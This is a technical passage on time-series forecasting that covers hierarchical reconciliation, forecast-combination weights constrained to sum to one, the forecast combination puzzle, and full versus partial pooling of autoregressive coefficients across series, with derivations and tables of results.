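Doumèche and colleagues use constraints to improve the estimation of the model's parameters. Reconciliation cannot do this because it happens after the parameters are estimated, which is how Doumèche explained the success of WeaKL-BU in the two-series simulation.

Suppose the correct forecast for a region is $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$, but the base model uses $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Multiplying this forecast by a constant scales both weights equally, so their ratio stays wrong. Reconciliation can correct the ratio only if another base forecast contains the same features in a different ratio. In the two-series simulation, WeaKL-BU jointly estimates the 40 coefficients in the models of the parts, while $G$ has six entries.

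The objection applies to regression-based reconciliation as well as to MinT. Dropping the constraint $GS = I$ lets the forecaster correct a forecast that is consistently too high or reacts too strongly, but most of the error in the relative weights that the base models give their features remains.

Reconciliation works with forecasts from any source, whereas WeaKL-BU needs the features of every series and a model that is linear in its coefficients. Brégère and Huard point out that the base forecasts may come from outside experts, or from models whose workings and data are unavailable to the person combining the forecasts. Reconciliation needs only the forecasts and, if that person wants to learn the weights, a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

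Adjusting the forecasts afterwards also takes little computation. Wickramasuriya reports an earlier simulation that reconciled almost 5.5 million series in less than ten minutes. For a hierarchy of that size, solving the WeaKL-G equations by the general formula would take about $10^{20}$ operations, even with a single coefficient per series.

Two R packages, presented in *FoReco and FoRecoML* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026), now make several of these methods easy to compare. The first covers classical and regression-based linear reconciliation, and the second uses machine learning to make nonlinear adjustments. Both also handle sums over time, such as monthly forecasts that must add up to an annual one. *A Trainable Reconciliation Method for Hierarchical Time-Series* (2021) presents an earlier nonlinear method, which learns the adjustment with an encoder–decoder neural network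 and satisfies the sums exactly. Nonlinear methods can make corrections that depend on the level of the forecasts, but like an unrestricted $G$, they have few past forecasts to learn from.

A forecaster can also use both approaches. WeaKL-BU forecasts are already coherent, so any reconciliation with $GS = I$ leaves them unchanged. WeaKL-G forecasts with a moderate penalty are slightly incoherent, and an orthogonal projection can make them coherent without increasing the total squared error.

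## Forecast combinations: weights that sum to one

Reconciliation combines forecasts of different series. Forecasters also combine several forecasts of the same series, and they usually require the weights to sum to one. Whether this constraint helps depends on the forecasts being combined.

### What the constraint does

Let $f_1, \dots, f_p$ be forecasts of the same outcome $y$, with errors $e_i = f_i - y$. The error of their combination is

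$$\sum_i w_i f_i - y = \Big(\sum_i w_i - 1\Big)y + \sum_i w_i e_i .$$

If the weights sum to one, the first term is zero and the combined forecast's error is a weighted average of the individual errors, so a combination of unbiased forecasts is also unbiased.

Zou and colleagues trace another argument for the constraint, based on the same equation, to Diebold (1988). If the weights sum to 0.9, the error contains $-0.1y$. Adding a constant of 5.5 gigawatts offsets this term when the load is at its mean of 55 gigawatts, but not at other loads. If a cold spell keeps the load at 70 gigawatts for a week, the part not offset makes the combination 1.5 gigawatts too low every day. The combination's errors are then correlated over time even if the individual forecasts' errors are not.

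### The weights with the smallest variance

Bates and Granger derived the best weights for two unbiased forecasts in 1969. Let the errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$. With weight $w$ on the first forecast and $1-w$ on the second, the combined error has variance

$$w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\sigma_{12} .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

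$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\sigma_{12}} .$$

The denominator is the variance of $f_1 - f_2$, the disagreement between the forecasts. Here are the results for error variances of 1 and 4:

| Correlation of the errors | Weight on first | Weight on second | Variance, best weights | Variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
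| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second forecast gets zero weight. At 0.8 it becomes useful again, with a negative weight, because the two forecasts tend to err in the same direction and the second errs by more. If they are 50 and 53, the gap suggests that both are too high, and the best combination is 49. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the general condition for two positive weights: the correlation must be below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.5.

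For $p$ forecasts whose errors have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights and the resulting variance are

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mathbf 1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This variance is never larger than that of the best single forecast, because putting all the weight on one forecast also satisfies the constraint.

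A forecaster can estimate the weights by regression. Substituting $w_p = 1 - w_1 - \dots - w_{p-1}$ into the combination gives

$$y - f_p = \sum_{i=1}^{p-1} w_i\,(f_i - f_p) + \text{error} .$$

The forecaster subtracts one forecast from the outcome and from all the other forecasts, then runs least squares without a constant. This is the substitution method for exact constraints, and the choice of forecast to subtract does not affect the result.

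### The case against the constraint

Zou and colleagues describe how Granger and Ramanathan argued against the constraint by comparing three regressions: one with free weights, one with weights that sum to one, and one with free weights and a constant. The third always fits the training data best, but only because it has the fewest restrictions. More importantly, when the forecasts are biased, its constant can remove a fixed bias and its free weights can remove a proportional one.

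The constraint can increase forecast error even when every forecast is unbiased. Suppose that load is $55 + a + b$, where $a$ depends on the weather, $b$ depends on industrial activity, and the two are independent with mean zero and variance 1. A weather specialist forecasts $f_1 = 55 + a$ and an industry specialist forecasts $f_2 = 55 + b$. Each forecast is the conditional mean given what that specialist knows. Under the constraint, the best combination is the simple average, which has error variance 0.5. But $f_1 + f_2 - 55$, whose weights sum to two, has no error. The average does worse because it halves both $a$ and $b$, even though the specialists' information about them does not overlap.

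Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied that restricting the weights can still make predictions more efficient, and found small gains when combining forecasts of US gross national product. Zou and colleagues prove that, for given forecasts, the constrained regression has the smallest variance and the regression with a constant has the largest. The earlier condition for a single relation therefore applies, so in a regression without a constant, the constraint reduces the error if the sum of the best weights differs from one by less than the standard error of the free regression's estimate of that sum.

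A compromise is to add a constant to the regression on differences, which removes a fixed bias while the weights still sum to one. The constant does not solve the specialists' problem, where the weights themselves need to be larger.

### Sum to one, non-negativity and shrinkage

Forecasters often impose the sum-to-one constraint together with other devices that have different effects, such as requiring non-negative weights. The weights 1.33 and −0.33 sum to one, but one is negative, while 0.5 and 0.3 are both non-negative but sum to 0.8. The combination is guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest forecasts only when the weights meet both conditions.

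With a correlation of 0.8 in the example above, adding non-negativity changes the weights to 1 and 0 and raises the variance from 0.8 to 1. This is a loss if the covariance matrix is known, but non-negativity can be a useful safeguard when the matrix is estimated. Zou and colleagues cite a result by Jagannathan and Ma that non-negativity gives the same weights as reducing some entries of the covariance matrix. In the example, it is equivalent to reducing the covariance from 1.6 to 1 and the second forecast's variance from 4 to 2.8.

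The sum-to-one constraint is an equation, so the general formula for the penalised risk applies to it. Requiring the weights to be non-negative imposes an inequality, and the problem then generally has no closed-form solution.

Shrinkage towards equal weights forbids nothing. It adds a penalty on the distance between the weights and $1/p$. When the weights sum to one, this is the same as an ordinary ridge penalty, because

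$$\sum_i w_i^2 = \sum_i \left(w_i - \tfrac1p\right)^2 + \tfrac1p .$$

*Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) shows that the penalty amounts to replacing $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma + \lambda I$, so the weights approach equality as $\lambda \to \infty$. With a correlation of 0.8, the example's weights become 1 and 0 at $\lambda = 0.6$, and 0.69 and 0.31 at $\lambda = 3$.

Without the constraint that the weights sum to one, the ordinary ridge penalty pulls them towards zero. Forecasts of a positive quantity then become too low unless a constant term makes up the difference.

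*No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) attributes egalitarian ridge, the regression version of shrinkage towards equal weights, to Diebold and Shin (2019), and an earlier Bayesian version to Diebold and Pauly (1990). Diebold and Shin also proposed a partially egalitarian method, which drops some forecasts and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) extends the idea to forecasts of whole distributions. As the penalty grows, the method becomes a search for the best simple average of a subset. This soon requires a lot of computation, since there are 38,760 ways to choose 6 forecasters out of 20.

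### The version in the WeaKL framework

The introduction to the paper by Doumèche and colleagues describes forecast combination as weighting forecasts under the constraint that the weights sum to one. The model in its appendix does something else. The weight on forecast $\ell$ at time $t$ is

$$\frac1p + h_\ell(t),$$

where $h_\ell$ is a sum of waves in time. The forecaster minimises the squared error of the combination plus a penalty on the size and roughness of each $h_\ell$. Subtracting the simple average of the forecasts from the outcome turns this into an ordinary penalised regression with a closed-form solution.

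The penalty pulls the weights towards equality but does not force the deviations $h_\ell(t)$ to add up to zero, so the sum of the weights, $1 + \sum_\ell h_\ell(t)$, can differ from one. This can help if all the forecasts gradually become too high, because the model can reduce all the weights together, which is impossible under the constraint.

A forecaster can also impose the constraint by requiring the coefficients of the $h_\ell$ to sum to zero for each wave. With 5 forecasts and 21 waves, this reduces the number of coefficients from 105 to 84. Doumèche and colleagues report no separate test of their combination model, so their benchmarks don't show whether the constraint would make it more or less accurate.

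The individual models must be trained on data from before the period used to learn the weights, so that overfitted models do not receive too much weight.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, the simple average often beats combinations with estimated optimal weights. Econometricians call this the forecast combination puzzle. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), Stock and Watson found in 2004 that the best weighting schemes often used the data little or not at all.

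The main explanation is estimation variance. The variance formula above treats the weight as a fixed number, but the forecaster has to estimate it. If the estimate $\hat w$ is independent of the current forecasts and correct on average, Claeskens and colleagues show that the variance of the combination becomes

$$V(w^*) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat w)\operatorname{Var}(f_1 - f_2),$$

where $V(w^*)$ is the variance at the best fixed weight. Equal weights have no such extra term.

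When $\hat w$ and the forecasts are dependent, the combination can also be biased, and the bias equals the covariance of $\hat w$ with $f_1 - f_2$. Weights that sum to one therefore guarantee an unbiased combination only if they are fixed or independent of the forecasts. However, this bias was negligible in Claeskens and colleagues' simulation.

For independent, normally distributed errors, estimating the weights by the regression on differences with $n$ past observations adds $V(w^*)/(n-2)$ to the variance of the combined forecast's error. When the error variances are 1 and 4 and the errors are uncorrelated, equal weights give a variance 0.45 higher than the best weights do, so estimated weights beat equal weights even with a short record. When the variances are 1 and 1.2 and the correlation is 0.8, the best weights are 0.72 and 0.28, but they reduce the variance only from 0.988 under equal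 weights to 0.966. The forecaster then needs about 45 observations before estimated weights beat equal weights, which is more than eleven years of quarterly forecasts.

With $p$ forecasts, the extra term is $V(w^*)(p-1)/(n-p)$. For ten forecasters and 40 quarters, it adds 30% to the variance. Under similar assumptions, dropping the sum-to-one constraint would increase this to about 34%. Equal weights remove all of the estimation error, but the constraint removes only a small part because it determines just one of the ten weights.

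Claeskens and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two, with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. Both used the true parameters, so only the weights had to be estimated, from 30 observations. The table gives the error variances from a million runs.

| $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ | Equal weights | Estimated, ignoring the covariance | Estimated, with the covariance |
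|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

In the first two rows, the best weights are close to equal, and estimating them with the covariance increases the variance by 3% to 4%, about as much as the formula predicts. In the last row, one forecast is much better than the other, and the estimated weights reduce the variance by 16%.

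Ignoring the covariance makes each weight inversely proportional to its forecast's error variance. This loses almost nothing in the first two rows and achieves most of the gain in the last. Smith and Wallis recommended this approach in 2009.

Estimating the correlation is risky because errors in it can change the weights a lot. In the example with variances 1 and 4, suppose the forecaster believes the correlation is 0.8 when it is zero. The weights of 1.33 and −0.33 then give a variance of 2.22, nearly three times the minimum and well above the 1.25 from equal weights. Assuming a correlation of zero when it is 0.8 gives a variance of 1.31, compared with a minimum of 0.80. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that estimated covariance matrices are especially unstable when correlations are high, as they often are for economic forecasts.

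Estimation variance explains the puzzle only if better weights would have gained little over equal weights. *Forecast combinations* reports that Elliott (2011) derived bounds on these gains and found that the gains were often too small to offset the estimation error. The same survey describes how Blanc and Setzer (2020) weigh the bias that equal weights add by underfitting the data against the variance that estimated weights add. According to *From Many Models, One* (2025), recent work by Elliott and Liao shows that the gains can be small even before accounting for estimation error, under restrictions on the covariance matrix motivated by real forecasts.

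Forecasters with similar training and the same data probably make similar errors of similar size. If the errors all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, equal weights are exactly optimal. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows more generally that when all forecasts are equally accurate on average, the best weights maximise the expected disagreement between them.

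### Recent attempts to beat the average

In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared weighting methods on M5, a 2020 competition to forecast Walmart sales. They combined the top-ranked teams' forecasts for 154 series, learning the weights on the first 21 days of the competition's forecast period and testing them on the last 7. The errors below are relative to those of a forecast that repeats the previous day's sales.

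| Method | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.348 | 0.353 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.347 | 0.352 |
| Weights assuming one common correlation | 0.351 | 0.353 |
| Best team on past data | 0.381 | 0.396 |
| Ridge regression with free weights | 0.430 | 0.560 |
| Su and colleagues' method | 0.340 | 0.337 |

Most methods that learn from past errors perform almost the same as the simple average. The ridge regression, which neither makes the weights sum to one nor shrinks them towards equality, is 24% worse with 5 teams and 58% worse with 10. It estimates up to ten weights from 21 days of data.

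The method of Su and colleagues improves on the simple average by 2.3% with 5 teams and 4.7% with 10. Its weights are non-negative and sum to one, and it shrinks them towards weights based on past accuracy instead of equal weights. It also gives less weight to forecasts far from today's average, so part of the gain may come from using today's forecasts, which the other learned weights ignore, rather than from better use of the past.

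Su and colleagues also tried the shrinkage methods of Diebold and Pauly and of Blanc and Setzer. Both did worse than the weights with one common correlation, and those weights only roughly matched the simple average. So shrinkage towards equal weights, a natural response to estimation variance, did not solve the puzzle here.

The test covers only one week of related series. The teams in the combination were also chosen by their competition ranking, which was based on the same 28 days, including the test week. This affects all the methods, but it means the teams were known to be good and were probably more alike in accuracy than a pool chosen in advance would be. Su and colleagues report that their method also beat the benchmarks on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a US survey of economic forecasts in which participants come and go.

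Another approach is to train a model on simulated data to choose the weights. *The Simulacrum* (2026) generates series as mixtures of an exponential smoothing process and an ARIMA process, with a known weight between 0 and 1, and trains a neural network to recover that weight. Simulation provides far more training examples than any single observed series. The network's weights are reliable for real data only if the data resemble such mixtures.

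### Reconciliation as a combination

The same weights appear in hierarchical forecasting. For one total and two parts, orthogonal projection changes the forecast of the total to

$$\tilde y_3 = \tfrac23\,\hat y_3 + \tfrac13\,(\hat y_1 + \hat y_2) .$$

Reconciliation combines a direct forecast of the total with the sum of the parts' forecasts, using weights that sum to one. In the 105/60/36 example, the reconciled total is $\tfrac23 \cdot 105 + \tfrac13 \cdot 96 = 102$. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2024), in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series*, attribute this reading of reconciliation to Hollyman and colleagues (2021) and to their own earlier work.

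By the Bates and Granger formula, these weights of 2/3 on the direct forecast and 1/3 on the sum of the parts are best if the three errors are uncorrelated with variance 1, because the direct forecast then has variance 1 and the sum has variance 2. If the total's error has variance 4 instead, the direct forecast should get a weight of $2/(4+2) = 1/3$, and the combined forecast is 99, the same as the earlier MinT result. For a total and its parts, MinT applies this formula to the direct and indirect forecasts.

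Orthogonal projection, like a simple average, uses fixed weights and so avoids estimation error, but its weights become very unequal when there are many parts. With one total and 304 parts, the direct forecast of the total gets a weight of 304/305. This is optimal only if the total's error is no larger than that of a single part and all the errors are uncorrelated, which is unlikely, so the weights can be far from the best ones.

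### Several forecasters and a hierarchy at once

An organisation may have several forecasts of every series and also need the results to add up. If it combines the forecasts separately for each series, the results are generally incoherent. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo combine the forecasts and make them coherent in one step.

Stack all the forecasts in a vector $\hat y$. Let $K$ be the matrix of zeros and ones that repeats each series' true value once for every forecast of it, so that $\hat y = Ky + \varepsilon$, and let $W$ be the covariance matrix of the errors $\varepsilon$. The method minimises

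$$(\hat y - Ky)^\top W^{-1}(\hat y - Ky) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Ry = 0,$$

where $R$ again computes the gaps. The solution first combines the forecasts,

$$\hat y^c = W_cK^\top W^{-1}\hat y, \qquad W_c = (K^\top W^{-1}K)^{-1},$$

and then applies the MinT formula to $\hat y^c$, with $W_c$ as the error covariance. If there is only one forecaster, this is MinT. If there is only one series, it is the combination of Bates and Granger. Forecasters may also leave out some of the series, in which case $K$ has fewer rows.

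Suppose one forecaster predicts 105 for a total and 60 and 36 for its two parts, each with error variance 1. Another predicts 115, 65 and 41, each with error variance 4. All the errors are uncorrelated. Weighting by inverse variance gives the forecasters weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for every series, so the combined forecasts are 107, 61 and 37. The total exceeds the sum of its parts by 9. Lowering the total by 3 and raising each part by 3 removes this gap and gives 104, 64 and 40.

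Reconciling each forecaster's numbers first and then combining them gives the same result here, because the weights are the same for every series. If the weights differed between series, the order would matter. For example, combining the reconciled forecasts with equal weights for the first part, but weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the total and the second part, gives a total of 104 and parts of 65.5 and 40, which sum to 105.5.

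If the forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is known, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo prove that no other linear, unbiased and coherent combination has a smaller error variance for any series. Combining and reconciling in separate steps generally loses information, because it ignores some of the correlations between forecasters and series.

The solution multiplies each forecaster's numbers by a weight matrix. When everyone forecasts every series, these matrices sum to the projection that makes $\hat y^c$ coherent. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo state that they sum to the identity matrix, which would be the direct counterpart of weights that sum to one, but this holds only for the combination step, before reconciliation. If the matrices still summed to the identity after reconciliation, two forecasters who both predicted the incoherent values 105, 60 and 36 would get them back unchanged. The projection leaves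 coherent forecasts unchanged, which is enough to keep the result unbiased.

The covariance matrix is much larger than in either separate problem. Three forecasters and 415 series give 1,245 forecasts, so $W$ has 775,635 distinct entries. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo therefore shrink the estimated covariances towards zero, or assume that errors are uncorrelated between forecasters or between series. In a simulation and on daily Australian electricity generation, they report better accuracy than equal weights, MinT with a single forecaster, and the two-step methods.

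## Sharing autoregressive weights across series

Weights that sum to one combine several forecasts of the same series. A forecaster with many similar series can also link their autoregressive weights, as in the two-city example, where $a_A = a_B$. Doumèche and colleagues do this for 304 tourism series. Since the relation between the weights is a guess, the forecaster has to decide how strongly to impose it.

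### From separate regressions to one pooled regression

Suppose there are $N$ series, and the forecast of series $i$ is a weighted sum of its last $p$ values, with weights $\theta_i$. Separate regressions estimate $Np$ weights. A pooled regression stacks the data of all the series and estimates only $p$. Between these extremes, the forecaster can penalise the distance from common weights by adding

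$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert\theta_i - \bar\theta\rVert^2, \qquad \bar\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\theta_i ,$$

to the empirical risk. This is the penalty $\lambda\lVert C\theta\rVert^2$ from before, with a matrix $P$ that stacks $N$ identity matrices. Doumèche and colleagues call it transfer learning.

Take two series with one lag each, whose separate estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 are equally precise. The penalised weights minimise

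$$(a_1 - 0.8)^2 + (a_2 - 0.4)^2 + \lambda\left[(a_1 - \bar a)^2 + (a_2 - \bar a)^2\right] .$$

The average of the two weights stays at 0.6, and the penalty divides each weight's deviation from that average by $1 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.7 and 0.5. As $\lambda \to \infty$, both approach 0.6.

When the estimates are not equally precise, let $s_i$ be the average squared lagged value of series $i$ and $\hat a_i$ its separate estimate. The solution is

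$$a_i = \frac{s_i\hat a_i + \lambda\bar a}{s_i + \lambda},$$

and in the limit every weight equals $\sum_i s_i\hat a_i / \sum_i s_i$. If $s_1 = 4$ and $s_2 = 1$, the weights at $\lambda = 1$ are 0.77 and 0.52, and the limit is 0.72. A series with values ten times as large has a hundred times the influence on the common weight. Forecasters can avoid this by dividing each series by its standard deviation before fitting. The autoregressive weights have no units, so they apply unchanged to the original series.

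Coefficients on other features do have units. A city with twice the population probably responds about twice as strongly to temperature. WeaKL-T, the estimator with shared weights, therefore lets the forecaster choose factors $\alpha_i$ such that $\alpha_i f_i \approx \alpha_j f_j$. Doumèche and colleagues print a matrix for this penalty that stacks the blocks $\alpha_i I$, but the relation requires $\alpha_i^{-1}I$. This does not affect their experiment because it sets every $\alpha_i$ to one.

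### Why own-lag forecasts add up only with equal weights

The load models with one lag each could satisfy the aggregation constraint only if their weights were equal. The same holds with more lags. Let $Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2$, and suppose that the forecast of each series uses only that series' own last $p$ values, with weight $a_{i,h}$ on lag $h$. The forecast of the total minus the sum of the parts' forecasts is

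$$\sum_{h=1}^p (a_{3,h} - a_{1,h})\,Y_{1,t-h} + \sum_{h=1}^p (a_{3,h} - a_{2,h})\,Y_{2,t-h} .$$

If all three series have the same weights, this expression is zero for every history. Conversely, if it is zero for every history, it must be zero when $Y_{1,t-h} = 1$ for one lag $h$ and all other past values of the parts are zero. In that case it equals $a_{3,h} - a_{1,h}$, so these two weights must be equal. The same argument for the second part gives $a_{3,h} = a_{2,h}$, and it works for every lag and any number of parts.

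The result doesn't depend on having assumed linear forecasts. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be any continuous functions of the series' own histories $u$, $v$ and $u+v$, with

$$f_3(u+v) = f_1(u) + f_2(v)$$

for all $u$ and $v$. Setting $v = 0$ gives $f_1(u) = f_3(u) - f_2(0)$, and setting $u = 0$ gives $f_2(v) = f_3(v) - f_1(0)$. Substituting both, the function $g(u) = f_3(u) - f_3(0)$ satisfies $g(u+v) = g(u) + g(v)$, and every continuous function with this property is linear. The three forecasts therefore have identical weights on the past and can differ only in their constants, which must add up too.

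*Hierarchically Regularized Deep Forecasting* (Paria, Sen and colleagues, 2021) uses the version in which all series share one function from the start. Its model includes an autoregression whose weights change over time, depending on the date and other common features, but are the same for every series at any given moment. The autoregression's forecasts therefore add up.

If all the bottom-level series use the same weights, summing their forecasts gives the same number as applying those weights to the total's past values. So the forecaster no longer has to choose between a direct and a bottom-up forecast of the total.

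### What pooling costs when the series differ

Suppose that half of a large number of series have a true autoregressive weight of 0.8 and half have 0.4, all with noise variance 1. The first group has variance 2.78 and the second 1.19, because a more persistent series accumulates more past noise. Pooled least squares weights the series accordingly, and its estimate approaches

$$\frac{0.8 \times 2.78 + 0.4 \times 1.19}{2.78 + 1.19} = 0.68 .$$

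The average weight is 0.6, and adding more series or using longer ones doesn't bring the estimate closer to it. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, cite Pesaran and Smith (1995) for this lasting bias in pooled dynamic regressions. In an autoregression, the coefficient affects how the series behaves, so differences between the coefficients are always correlated with the regressors.

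For forecasting, the inconsistency is less harmful than it sounds. A common weight of 0.68 gives a lower average squared forecast error than 0.6 would. The real cost is that no common weight suits both groups. Pesaran and colleagues derive this cost in general. For a large number of series with $T$ observations each, the average squared forecast errors are approximately

$$\text{separate: } \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{h}{T}, \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \bar\sigma^2 + \Delta ,$$

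where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average noise variance and $h/T$ comes from estimating each series' coefficients. The cost of pooling is

$$\Delta = \frac1N\sum_i\mathbb{E}\left(w_i^\top\eta_i\right)^2 - \bar q^\top\bar Q^{-1}\bar q .$$

Here $w_i$ holds the features of series $i$, $\eta_i$ is the difference between its coefficients and the average ones, $\bar Q$ is the average of $\mathbb{E}\,w_iw_i^\top$, and $\bar q$ is the average of $\mathbb{E}\,w_iw_i^\top\eta_i$. The first term is the error from using the average coefficients for every series, which is 0.079 in the example. The second term, 0.013, is the reduction in this error from using the pooled coefficient of 0.68 instead of the average of 0.6. This leaves $\Delta = 0.067$.

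Pooling has the lower error when $\Delta < h/T$. In the example $h$ is about 1, so pooling is better for series with fewer than 15 observations. Since $\Delta$ doesn't shrink as $T$ grows, separate regressions are eventually better whenever the series differ at all.

A weighted average of the two forecasts can beat both. If the regressors are unrelated to past noise, the best weight on the separate forecast is $\Delta/(\Delta + h/T)$. Using this formula, the errors in excess of the noise variance are:

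| Observations per series | Separate | Pooled | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.040 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.009 |

The formula needs another term in a real autoregression because the separate estimates are slightly biased in short samples. Pesaran and colleagues estimate this bias by fitting each half of a series separately and comparing the average of the two estimates with the estimate from the full series.

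Their results also assume that the series are independent of one another, but regional series in a hierarchy usually share shocks such as cold weather or a recession. The errors in their separate estimates are then correlated and average out less, so pooling reduces the variance less than it would with the same number of independent series.

### One function for series that differ

The case for pooling doesn't rest entirely on similar series. Forecasters call a single function fitted to many series a global model, and Montero-Manso and Hyndman argued in 2021 that such a model can match separately fitted ones even when the series have little in common. One way to see this is to give the common model more lags. Without noise, a series that shrinks to 0.8 of its value each period and one that shrinks to 0.4 both satisfy

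$$Y_t = 1.2\,Y_{t-1} - 0.32\,Y_{t-2} ,$$

so one pair of weights forecasts both perfectly.

Noise removes most of this advantage. In the example with noise variance 1, the best common weights on two lags are about 0.64 and 0.06, and adding the second lag reduces the excess error only from 0.067 to 0.063.

A nonlinear global model can adapt to each series much better than a linear one. For example, a single function can estimate an autoregression from a series' history and extrapolate it, which reproduces the separate regressions exactly. This function is nonlinear because the estimated weight depends on the same data that it multiplies, so its forecasts generally don't add up, by the result on own-lag forecasts. A forecaster who uses only own lags therefore can't have a function that both adapts to each series and gives coherent forecasts without further adjustment.

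### Partial pooling on simulated and real data

The penalty on the distance from common weights requires a value for $\lambda$. Empirical Bayes methods calculate the amount of shrinkage from the spread of the estimates across series. For a single coefficient with sampling variance $v_i$ and true variance $\tau^2$ across series, the estimate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_i}\,\hat a_i + \frac{v_i}{\tau^2 + v_i}\,\bar a ,$$

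where $\bar a$ is the average of the separate estimates. With equal sampling variances this is the penalised solution with $\lambda = v/\tau^2$, the same form as the best penalty for a false relation. With several coefficients, the method shrinks those that vary little across series more than those that vary a lot, whereas the transfer-learning penalty uses one $\lambda$ for all of them.

Pesaran and colleagues use a version proposed by Hsiao and colleagues in 1999. This version estimates $\tau^2$ by the variance of the separate estimates, which also includes their sampling noise, so it shrinks too little. If $\tau^2 = v$, the estimated spread is about $2v$, and the separate estimate gets a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. The error is then $0.56v$, compared with $0.50v$ at the best weight and $v$ without shrinkage, so the method still achieves most of the possible reduction in error.

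The comparison uses 100 simulated series, each depending on its own previous value and one other variable. The table gives squared errors relative to those of separate regressions when the predictors are one standard deviation from their means. In the first two columns, only the intercepts differ between series. In the last two, the slopes differ as well, and the autoregressive weights are spread over a range of width 1.

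| Method | Equal slopes, T = 20 | Equal slopes, T = 100 | Different slopes, T = 20 | Different slopes, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.744 | 1.065 | 1.049 | 1.572 |
| Common slopes, own intercepts | 0.752 | 0.972 | 1.388 | 1.540 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.804 | 0.979 | 0.881 | 0.995 |
| Combination of separate and pooled | 0.806 | 0.985 | 0.855 | 0.995 |

Full pooling reduces the error by a quarter in short series with equal slopes but raises it by 57% in long series with different slopes. Partial pooling reduces the error slightly less in the first case and does not raise it in the second.

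The January 2026 version of the paper also tests the methods on real data. One application forecasts quarterly house-price growth in 362 US metropolitan areas, and the other forecasts monthly inflation for up to 187 components of the consumer price index. Both use rolling windows of 60 observations. The models include some common predictors besides each series' own lags, such as national house-price growth. This table shows the average squared error relative to separate regressions and the share of series for which each method has the lower error:

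| Method | House prices: error | House prices: areas improved | Inflation: error | Inflation: components improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.920 | 61% | 0.878 | 44% |
| Common slopes, own intercepts | 0.936 | 59% | 0.883 | 51% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.892 | 98% |
| Combination of separate and pooled | 0.920 | 94% | 0.930 | 73% |

For inflation, pooling has the lowest average error of these methods but makes the forecasts of most components worse. A minority of volatile components that gain a lot must dominate the average. In tests on individual components, the pooled forecasts are significantly more accurate than the separate ones for 35 components and significantly less accurate for 60. Empirical Bayes forecasts are significantly more accurate than the separate ones for 134 and significantly less accurate for none.

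Pooling also does worse where separate regressions have little estimation error, as they do when the predictors are close to their historical averages. In those quarters, the pooled house-price forecasts had a 16% higher squared error than the separate ones.

### Children that resemble their parent

In a hierarchy, the forecaster can pull each series' coefficients towards those of the total above it. Paria and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce the error when the parts, or children, resemble their parent. They consider $L$ children whose values over $T$ periods are

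$$y_n = B\theta_n + w_n ,$$

where the $K$ columns of $B$ are known patterns common to all the series, such as seasonal waves. The noise $w_n$ is independent across periods and children, with variance $\sigma^2$. The parent is the average of the children and not their sum, so its noise variance is only $\sigma^2/L$.

The forecaster first estimates the parent's coefficients $\hat\theta_0$ by least squares. Then, for each child, the forecaster minimises

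$$\frac1T\lVert y_n - B\theta_n\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta_n - \hat\theta_0\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose that each child's true coefficients are within a distance $\beta$ of the parent's and that no row of $B$ is longer than $r$. With $\lambda = \sigma^2K/(T\beta^2)$, the expected squared error of the child's fitted values is at most

$$3\,\frac{\sigma^2K}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2K}{Tr^2\beta^2}} + 6\,\frac{\sigma^2K}{TL} .$$

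A separate regression has error $\sigma^2K/T$. The first term of the bound comes from estimating how the child differs from its parent, and it disappears as $\beta \to 0$. The second comes from the error in the parent's coefficients.

The factors 3 and 6 come from a triangle inequality in the proof. Because of them, the bound guarantees an improvement only with more than six children, even if the children are identical. But when the children are identical, the penalty weight is infinite, so every child gets the parent's coefficients and the exact error is $\sigma^2K/(TL)$, an $L$-fold reduction.

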